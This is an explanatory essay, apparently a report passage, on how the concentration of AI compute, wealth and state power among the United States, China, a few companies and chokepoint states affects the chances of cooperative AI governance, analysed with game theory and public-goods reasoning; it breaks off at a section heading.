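# Concentrated power and whether transformative AI is governed cooperatively or by a few actors

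## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The governments of the United States and China might settle the rules for it between themselves, which would shut out most of the people affected. Or a hundred governments might sign a treaty that the United States and China ignore. That would include many more people, but the treaty would not bind the two countries whose companies build most of the leading systems. The question is how the distribution of wealth, computing power and state power affects which of these happens, and whether countries agree on common rules at all.

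Both cases have imperfect real-world counterparts. After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) give matching accounts. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. So far the agreement is a promise to talk and contains no rules.

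There is also a real example of the hundred governments, in nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test or acquire nuclear weapons, as Shetty explains in *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). By November 2026, 101 of the world's 197 states had signed or joined it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). The Monitor still considers the treaty useful, because each state that joins gives up the weapons for itself and adds to the pressure on the rest. Military AI offers a closer parallel. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed 20 non-binding principles on AI in warfare, as the newspaper Dawn reported. A later list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 45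 countries, but not the United States or China.

### How many decide, and whom they answer to

These cases differ in how many parties decide and in how far those parties answer to the people affected, that is, whether those people can find out about a decision, object to it, and get it changed. These two differences are easy to confuse, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a reason to separate them. It argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread control of AI is automatically safe, because the consequences depend on accountability and on whether anyone can contest decisions.

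| Who decides | Number of deciders | Whom the deciders answer to |
|---|---|---|
| One company, judging alone when its new model is safe to release | One | Owners and customers, plus any regulator able to enforce the law |
| One state, legislating for the companies on its soil | One | Its own citizens, if its elections and courts work; no foreigners |
| Two powers, making a deal | Two | At most the citizens of those two countries |
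| Nearly all states, under a universal treaty | Almost 200 | Every member government, and the citizens of those governments that answer to their own people |

Lower rows of the table have more deciders, but not necessarily more accountability. A democracy that legislates alone may answer to more people than two autocrats who make a pact. Even a universal treaty would fall well short of rule by everyone, because almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Formal membership can also overstate how many parties decide. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance.

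Cooperative governance here means rules for AI that many affected parties help to make and that bind even the strongest actors. Neither opening case qualifies. The two-power deal binds the strongest actors but was made without most of the affected parties, and the treaty has many parties but does not include the strongest. Governance by a few means that one actor or a handful make the decisions without needing anyone else's consent. This can be true even when a treaty has a hundred signatories.

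### What counts as transformative, and where power gathers

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean possible future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the size of the AI's effect, not on its design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would probably qualify, but a collection of narrower systems might too. The definition is loose because "comparable" has no agreed measure. Open Philanthropy adopted the term, and Muehlhauser wrote on its behalf in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

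The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other states could probably keep up militarily. But if there were a sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, the first state to reach it could gain a decisive advantage over all the others.

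Power is concentrated when a few states, companies or people hold most of the means to act or to stop others from acting. This can happen at three levels.

Power over AI can be concentrated among states, among companies, or within a single state or company. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a world with two AI powers, the United States, which had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025, and China, which had 15 percent. Among companies, concentration depends on how few frontier developers there are, meaning companies or state projects that build the most capable models. Segal thinks such firms could set safety standards that pre-empt government rules, or cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute. Within a single state or company, concentration depends on how many people have a real say in what it does. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000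 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and projects that large need some willing cooperation from the people who carry them out. A leader with an AI workforce might need very little, which is why some writers worry about AI-enabled coups.

Power can spread at one level while becoming more concentrated at another. If twenty rival states had advanced AI and each was ruled by a dictator, power would be spread among states but concentrated within them. 80,000 Hours gives a more immediate example, in which stricter government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

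### Why parties that would gain from restraint may still race

Suppose two states can each fund a research programme that makes AI systems easier to control. Each programme costs its funder 3 units and is worth 2 to each state, because the results protect both. Such research is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. If both states pay, each receives 4, spends 3 and comes out 1 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 1 while the other gains 2 by free riding, which means taking the benefit without paying.

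Each state does better here by free riding, whatever the other does, since 2 is better than 1 and 0 is better than a loss of 1. Both therefore free ride and get nothing, when each could have had 1 if both had cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by how each player ranks the four outcomes. From best to worst, they are cheating a partner who cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual cheating, and cooperating with a partner who cheats.

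The same logic applies to harms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats losing control of a superintelligent system as a "public cost", because it would threaten both the state that built the system and that state's rival.

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma: they want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to hold themselves back while adversaries move fast. The label fits only if both sides would do better under mutual restraint than under mutual recklessness, and they may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two reckless developers earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn only 1 each. If just one is reckless, it earns 2.4 and its careful rival earns 0.6. Recklessness is the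 better choice for each developer and for the pair, so there is no dilemma, and game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. The dilemma appears only once reckless play carries an accumulating risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two careful players then expect 59 each, while two reckless players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual care becomes the better joint result once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. Governments that believe the risk is well below such a threshold are in Deadlock, and more trust between them would not help.

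An assurance game is more hopeful, because each side holds back if it trusts the other to. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma, think two states deciding whether to build superintelligence are in this position. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be greater than one in two.

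The disagreement is over that figure for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a race to risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, so that even the winner gains little. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on standard games, instead classifies races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas and reserves the assurance game, which it calls the stag hunt, for the adoption of safe practices.

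Two recent models suggest that which game rivals are playing depends heavily on how large the danger is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome if states think catastrophe would be a small loss compared with the value of winning. If they think the loss would be larger, an assurance game is possible, and if larger still, both states pause unprompted. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two profit-seeking firms. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only "pacing" is stable when it is high. In pacing, the leading firm stops at some point and waits for safety measures or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Such models can't be used to determine how large the danger actually is, but they explain how well-informed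 people can disagree about which game the same rivalry is.

In bargaining, a party's outside option is what it can expect to get if there is no agreement. The better that option is, the more the party can demand and the more easily it can walk away. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards the two results as equally ruinous, it builds the superintelligence. Its outside option is then a 10 percent risk of ruin, so a treaty has to offer a lower risk, perhaps by making secret Chinese development very unlikely.

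A deal that would benefit both sides can also fail because one side could later gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem. Suppose one state could sell another the chips it needs in return for a share of the wealth that the buyer's AI will produce. Once the buyer has its AI, it may no longer need the seller. The seller foresees this and refuses the deal. Verification, meaning methods for checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, works well in an assurance game, where each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing. It helps the seller of chips much less, because the buyer could break the deal openly.

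### Cause and effect may run both ways

Concentrated power may change the chance of an agreement, and the lack of an agreement may also concentrate power. Katzke and Futerman describe one route, in which a state in a race builds its system quickly, in secret and without public input. The few people who control the result, whether in a company or in the security services, then hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state holds over foreigners. 80,000 Hours adds a feedback effect, in which the prospect of someone gaining extreme power raises the stakes of competition and makes powerful actors more willing to take risks to avoid losing.

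Agreements can also concentrate power. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics warn government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A treaty in which two powers limited who may build advanced AI could likewise protect those two powers.

This makes the historical record harder to interpret. If technologies held by only a few states rarely came under shared rules, the concentration may have prevented the rules, or the lack of rules may have let the leading states pull further ahead. The order of events and evidence of what negotiators wanted at the time can help distinguish these explanations.

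### The rival hypotheses

A few parties may reach agreement more easily than many. They have fewer demands to reconcile and fewer partners to watch, and each would suffer so much of the harm from a disaster that it has less reason to free ride. The US–China dialogue came out of a single state visit. The military AI summits, by contrast, have been losing support. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements for the 2026 text shortly after the summit, against more than 60 for its predecessor. But this comparison favors the two powers, since agreeing to talk is easy. If the hypothesis is right, small groups should also reach agreements that require their members to give something up.

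The most powerful actors may not need an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who sees a mismatch in AI governance: those with the most leverage to regulate have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. In bargaining terms, the leaders' outside option, which is to go without an agreement, is too good. They would probably sign only if their lead shrank or they came to believe that a disaster would reach them too. Losing control of AI is the obvious example of such a disaster, because a lead offers no protection against it.

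The remaining hypothesis is that whatever governments agree on may be captured, meaning that a small group gains control of an institution, or of an AI system, that was meant to serve a wider public. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes pressure from AI developers, which have a reason to push governments for weaker rules when caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage. In the experts' collective judgement, the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure is 14 to 17 percent if nothing changes. If capture is the main problem, governments will reach agreements, but enforcement will be weakest where it would most hurt the leading actors.

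A single agreement could confirm all of these. Two governments might reach a deal quickly because it leaves out every limit that would make either of them lose its lead, and then let the companies they regulate draft the details.

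## Who controls advanced AI, wealth and state power today?

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, is the easiest kind of power over AI to measure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues on the website of Oxford University's AI governance group, gives the same shares as Segal, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, and adds 5 percent for the European Union. Its figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public list of AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together). Segal's figures almost certainly come from the same list, so the two sources do not confirm each other.

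The list depends on what owners disclose, and it covers only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The memo's chart gives the United States, China and the rest of the G7 a combined total of about 1.4 million "H100-equivalents" in October 2025 (one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The 75/15/5 split is therefore right only if the missing clusters are distributed much like the listed ones. China is the most likely exception, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this data as lower bounds because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

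In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates that rely on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, and the records show where they go next. Epoch AI then added the chips China makes for itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The difference from the earlier 75 percent doesn't indicate a fall, because the two methods count different things. The American share seems to be growing. It was 78 percent for compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to a report from Taipei by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

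China's share also depends on the unit. It is about 18 percent of chips but 10 percent of computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. This is why *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an American lead of only three to one in chips for the end of 2025 (14.3 million against 4.6 million), while the customs data imply a lead of about seven to one in computing power.

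Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If a count missed all of them, correcting it would shift about 4 percent of the world total to China at the median estimate and about 9 percent at the highest. Chinese companies also rent compute in foreign data centres, and a count by location assigns that compute to the host country. None of these corrections comes close to changing the two countries' ranking.

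### How concentrated is that?

Economists often summarise a set of shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one party has everything and approaches 0 if many parties have a little each. Squaring gives the largest shares most of the weight. For the estimate above,

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.59.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same concentration, which here is about 1.7. (The rest of the world's 5 percent of compute would add at most 0.0025 to the index.) For the compute acquired in early 2026, the American share alone adds 0.78², or 0.61, to the index, so the concentration is equivalent to at most 1.6 equal-sized parties.

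World output is much more evenly spread than compute. By the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, the United States produces about 26 percent of world GDP, the European Union 18 percent and China 17 percent, and no other economy reaches 4 percent. The index is roughly 0.13, equivalent to between seven and eight equal parties. Military spending, a crude measure of state power, is similarly concentrated. The United States accounted for 37 percent of it in 2024 and China for 12 percent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The index for military spending is about 0.16, equivalent to six equal parties. Compute is therefore around four times as concentrated as output or military spending. A negotiation would have to include Europe, and probably Japan and India, if influence followed GDP, but hardly anyone except the United States if it followed compute.

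The result depends on who counts as one party, because the US government itself owns very few of these chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the five had equal shares, they would add 5 × 0.142², or 0.10, to a concentration index calculated by company, which corresponds to at most ten equal owners. The true number is lower because Google owns more than any of the others, according to Epoch AI. So there are fewer than two effective parties if the US government can direct these companies, and several if it can't.

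Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the company shares by starting from chipmakers' reported revenue and dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Simulations then show how far off the result could be. The figures leave out smuggled chips. They also measure ownership rather than use, an important difference here because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, although all three build competing models. Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. Much of it is used to recommend videos, place advertisements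 and serve ordinary cloud customers, so its owners could in principle redirect it.

### Models, money and researchers

China looks much closer to the United States in counts of models. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. But deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and the count gives a small model the same weight as an enormous one. Poleg adds up the estimated training computation of the models in Epoch AI's database, splitting multinational models equally between their countries. By that measure, the United States and China account for nearly all the computation, and South Korea's five models add very little.

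The United States leads China in AI investment by about 23 to one or three to one, depending on what is counted. *US vs China*, a website that relays Stanford's figures, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts for AI infrastructure spending that year of over $300 billion by American companies and nearly $100 billion in China. Private investment excludes state money and probably most of what large companies spend from their own earnings, so it understates China's spending on AI. Such omissions don't as easily explain the gap in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

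Researchers are the most mobile of these resources, and each country's share depends on whether they are counted by where they work or where they come from. A ranking from The Economist, reproduced in the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026), assigns papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to the country where the first author works. China and the United States lead it. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than these two. A Canadian working in San Francisco counts as American in the ranking but as a potential Canadian asset in the memo. These 87 are the most that other countries could hope to attract, and the figure gives little indication of how many would move.

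### What smaller states can block

A state with almost no compute may still control something that everyone with compute needs. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* places five countries on the critical path for making advanced AI chips.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. The Dutch government can refuse to license their export and so stop another country from building the most advanced chip factories. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, cites Dutch, Japanese and American restrictions on chipmaking equipment as a reason compute is scarce in China. Such restrictions take effect slowly because machines already delivered keep working.

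Taiwan's power would take effect much sooner. One company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A halt in its production would cut off most new supply to both the United States and China within months, though existing data centres would keep running. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Memory rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI data reported by Digital Today. Withholding memory could hold back a chipmaker such as China's Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says that share could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei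 can't get foreign memory.

The chip shortage strengthens all three positions. By May 2026, chip production had become the binding limit on how fast companies could add compute, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). But these positions only give their holders the power to obstruct, and the Netherlands does not gain a frontier model from its position. So far the holders have used this power against China, in line with US policy. Using it against the United States would be much harder because ASML's machines contain American parts, TSMC's biggest customers are American, and both Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support. An outright refusal to supply the United States might hurt the refusing state first, so these chokepoints are more useful for bargaining over terms than for stopping the United States altogether.

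### Who controls the companies

Epoch AI names five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. At three of them, founders can outvote all other shareholders. Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, both through shares that carry ten votes each.

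OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a non-profit foundation with the power to appoint its board and Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest investors as well as its main suppliers of compute. An investor without a vote may still have considerable influence if the company needs that investor's chips to train its next model.

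Formal control can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, under pressure from staff and investors. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, unanimously fired its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and unanimously reinstated him 11 days later. The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" (*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026), and President Trump later said he had felt very strongly that Huang should return.

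In China the state's influence is more routine. When the US government agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip there again, Chinese authorities told the country's AI companies not to buy it, and Nvidia sold none, according to Brookings. The companies obeyed even though they were short of compute. The state can also gain a formal role with a very small investment. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received a board seat. Majority private ownership is therefore not enough to show that a Chinese developer is independent. The Nvidia episode is a reason for some caution about assuming independence in the United States too.

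Some private fortunes are now large enough to affect AI directly, apart from any lobbying they pay for. In October 2025 Forbes estimated Musk's wealth at $500 billion, the first fortune of that size. On paper, that would cover ten years of compute spending at the level OpenAI committed to for 2026, about $50 billion. In practice, most of such a fortune is shares in the owner's companies, and selling them quickly would lower their price and reduce the owner's voting power. The *World Inequality Report 2026* found that wealth is also highly concentrated globally, with fewer than 60,000 people owning three times as much as the poorer half of humanity.

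### What spreads and what stays at the frontier

AI capabilities spread much faster than the compute behind them, partly because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models are closer to the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of some at only three months for certain capabilities. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. All these lags come from benchmarks, which cover only some of what people want from a model.

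Falling cost is the other reason. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, work that costs $1,300 today would cost $100 in a year and about $8 in two. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary widely, from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, a small government could afford a capability in a few years that only large companies can afford today.

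The cost of staying at the frontier is rising. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A country can therefore find last year's AI cheaper every month while becoming less likely to build next year's. Matching another country's model also doesn't mean matching its total capacity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment, since a firm with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product but can't make as many or experiment as freely. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

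Access to older models is therefore different from control of the frontier. A hospital in Kenya can run a good model at low cost, but whoever controls the frontier decides which capabilities to develop next, who gets them first and what testing comes before release. Governments that buy closed models from American companies have access only on the seller's terms. Downloading a model's weights makes them less dependent on the developer, but Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous.

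If that pressure fails, the same diffusion limits what the leaders control. Open models may match a dangerous capability within months of the first company or government reaching it, and it may run on a home computer after about a year. The leaders can decide alone when such a capability first appears, but keeping it from spreading would also require the consent of whoever publishes the best open models. Many of those developers are currently in China.

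## Is cooperation easier or harder when a few parties hold most of the power and wealth?

A country that holds most of the world's AI compute might pay for some kinds of protection itself, without waiting for a treaty. The usual argument for this comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes his central claim, that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", which she says became known as the zero contribution thesis. Olson made exceptions for groups whose members are coerced or given some other special incentive, and for quite small groups. A group with one very large member can behave much like a small one.

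A public good, such as a method for detecting whether an AI model is deceiving its users, might cost 10 and be worth 40 to the world in total. A state that gets half of the benefit gains 20, so it will pay the whole 10. If ten states share the benefit equally, each gains only 4, so none will pay, although together they would gain 30 after paying the cost. In general, a state will pay alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total value, which is a quarter here. At most three states can have more than a quarter each.

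Two large states are in a more awkward position than a single dominant one, because each can wait for the other to pay. If the United States and China each got half of the benefit, each would pay its 10 if it had to, but would rather the other paid. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. If the two can't coordinate, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike has each paying half the time, so a quarter of the time nobody pays.

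Olson's condition depends on a party's share of the benefit, which can be very different from its share of the resources needed to provide the good. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, 26 percent of its output and 4 percent of its people. If the good mainly protects economies, the American share of the benefit is just above the quarter needed in this example. If it mainly protects lives, and the US government counts only American lives, the share is far too small. But the required share is smaller when the good is more valuable. If the good were worth 4,000 in total, even 1 percent of the benefit would be worth 40, four times the cost. So if a safety method would prevent a global catastrophe, its cost is unlikely to stop a large government from funding it. Doubt about whether the method works, or hope that someone else will pay, seems a more likely obstacle.

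Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the same reasoning to NATO and the United Nations in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They concluded that alliances spend too little overall and that the larger members pay more than their proportional share. To see how both results arise, suppose an alliance can buy a shared good in four instalments, which cost 10 each and are worth 40, 24, 16 and 12 to the alliance as a whole. All four are worth buying, but a state that receives half of the benefit values them at 20, 12, 8 and 6, so it buys only the first two. An ally that receives a tenth of the benefit gains 6.4 from those two and pays nothing. Olson's encyclopedia entry *Collective Action* (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

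Olson and Zeckhauser's data on NATO and the UN supported these conclusions, but the evidence is imperfect because military budgets also serve national purposes. For example, an American aircraft carrier in the Pacific does little to defend Belgium, so counting it as a contribution to NATO overstates the American share.

### One dominant state or a small group

In international relations, a similar idea became hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that concentrating power in one dominant state (a hegemon) helps strong international regimes (sets of rules and institutions for some issue) to develop. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer lead the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. By the end of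 the 1980s, according to Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, the theory was American political scientists' most prominent approach to explaining economic relations among the advanced capitalist countries since 1945. It is hard to test because the modern world economy has had very few dominant states.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the name covered two theories. In the benevolent version, the dominant state provides the good and everyone gains. In the coercive version, it makes the others contribute. Suppose the good from the earlier example, which costs 10, is worth 20 to one dominant state and 4 to each of five smaller states. If the dominant state charges each smaller state 2, it recovers the full cost and each smaller state still gains 2. If it charges 4.5, it makes a profit of 12.5 on top of its own benefit, and each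 smaller state is worse off than it would be without the good. An observer who checked only whether the good was provided and whether all six states contributed would see successful cooperation in both cases.

Both versions assume that the issues are public goods and that states can't act collectively without a leader. Snidal disputed the second assumption and argued that a small group could take the dominant state's place. In the example of the ten equal states, each gains 4 from the good, so if three of them split the cost, each pays 3.33 and comes out 0.67 ahead. None of the three will leave, because the remaining two would have to pay 5 each for a benefit of 4 and would give up. A group of four is less stable because if one member leaves, the other three will still provide the good, and the one that left will get its 4 for free. The smallest group that can afford the good is therefore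 the most stable, since its members all know that it would fail without them.

The other seven states free ride, and the three can do little about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, a subgroup can't punish free riders by refusing to cooperate without harming its own interests, so it has to withhold something else. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studied withholding trade, since cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding. It found that linking trade to the supply of a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. For AI, the obvious thing to withhold is chips. A threat by the United States to withhold them would be credible only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands went along with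 it, so even coercion by the strongest state would take some cooperation.

Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that states can cooperate without a dominant power and that international regimes make this easier. Regimes give states information about one another and spare them from negotiating every issue from scratch. This weakens the case that cooperation requires a dominant power, but it doesn't show that cooperation can survive however widely power is spread, since three states can monitor one another much more easily than a hundred can.

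A small group that cooperates well may also leave everyone else further behind. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes how people cooperate more when they can choose their partners, because cooperators find one another and avoid being exploited. But people also choose partners for their resources and productivity, so the rich and capable tend to end up together. If the leading AI powers behaved the same way, they might cooperate closely on safety while the rest of the world had no say in which risks they worked on.

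### Research can come from one party, but restraint can't

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways that contributions to a public good can combine. In the traditional case, the amount of the good is the sum of all contributions. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, and with a weakest-link good, only the smallest does. If three states contribute 9, 4 and 1, the amount is 14 under the sum rule, 9 under best-shot and 1 under weakest-link.

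Published safety research is close to a best-shot good. Once one laboratory has published a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, a second laboratory adds little by finding it again. Restraint is closer to a weakest-link good, because if one uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster, everyone's safety depends largely on the least careful developer.

A dominant state can therefore supply best-shot goods by itself. It has the most compute and researchers, and probably a large stake in the result. But it can't supply restraint by itself, because if the United States stopped training more powerful models and China did not, the world's safety would depend on how careful China was. A leader that is far enough ahead may still be able to pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but its pause protects others only until the followers catch up.

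Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. The result seems to contradict pessimism about restraint. Nobody can free ride on a weakest-link good, because anyone who contributes less lowers the total.

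Suppose ten states play an assurance game in which each chooses a level of care, and the lowest level chosen is the level of safety for all of them. Each unit of care lowers a state's own payoff by 1, and each unit of safety raises every state's payoff by 2. If all ten choose 5, each gains 10 from safety and loses 5 to care, for a payoff of 5. A state that drops to 4 gets only 4, because it gains 1 from taking less care and loses 2 from lower safety. A state that rises to 6 also gets 4, because it takes more care without raising the level of safety. So no state gains by changing its level alone.

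The example leaves out competition between AI developers. If a state gains 1.5 in commercial or military advantage for every unit its care falls below that of its rivals, dropping from 5 to 4 nets it 5.5, and dropping to zero nets it 7.5. All ten states have the same incentive, so they all end up at zero, where nobody has an advantage and everyone nets nothing. Safety still depends on the weakest link, but the incentives are now those of a prisoner's dilemma. This may be why the economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods covers "mutual restraint" and weakest links in separate chapters.

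How dominance affects restraint depends partly on how many parties could do the damage. If each state has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping to its limits, two states will both do so 90 percent of the time, ten will all do so 60 percent of the time, and twenty only 36 percent. Concentration helps here because fewer parties can fail. But this benefit depends on how few parties have the dangerous capability, which isn't the same as how few hold most of the compute. If only three companies can afford to train a dangerous model, only three parties can fail. Once someone publishes such a model and it runs on a home computer, that number may rise to millions, regardless of the American share of compute.

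A dominant party can also use its wealth to strengthen the weak links. In a model of climate agreements, *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2021) found that payments from rich countries led poor countries to cut emissions more, even without binding enforcement, and raised total welfare. Such payments seem promising for a state that is careless because care is expensive. They are much less promising for a rival that cuts corners to win, since the payment would have to match what the rival thinks winning is worth.

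Many real goods fall between these types. *Transnational Public Goods (2001)* examines "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contribution matters most but extra effort elsewhere still helps, and finds that suitable institutions can make all parties better off without outside enforcement. Defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks is probably like this, because a country gains something from protecting itself even if attackers can get in through a neighbour. Safety research can also change type between discovery and use. Discovering a technique is best-shot, but if the danger is global, every developer has to use it, which may take time and reduce performance. A dominant state could discover and publish the technique alone, but would still need other developers to adopt it.

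### What happens when rich and poor players share a problem

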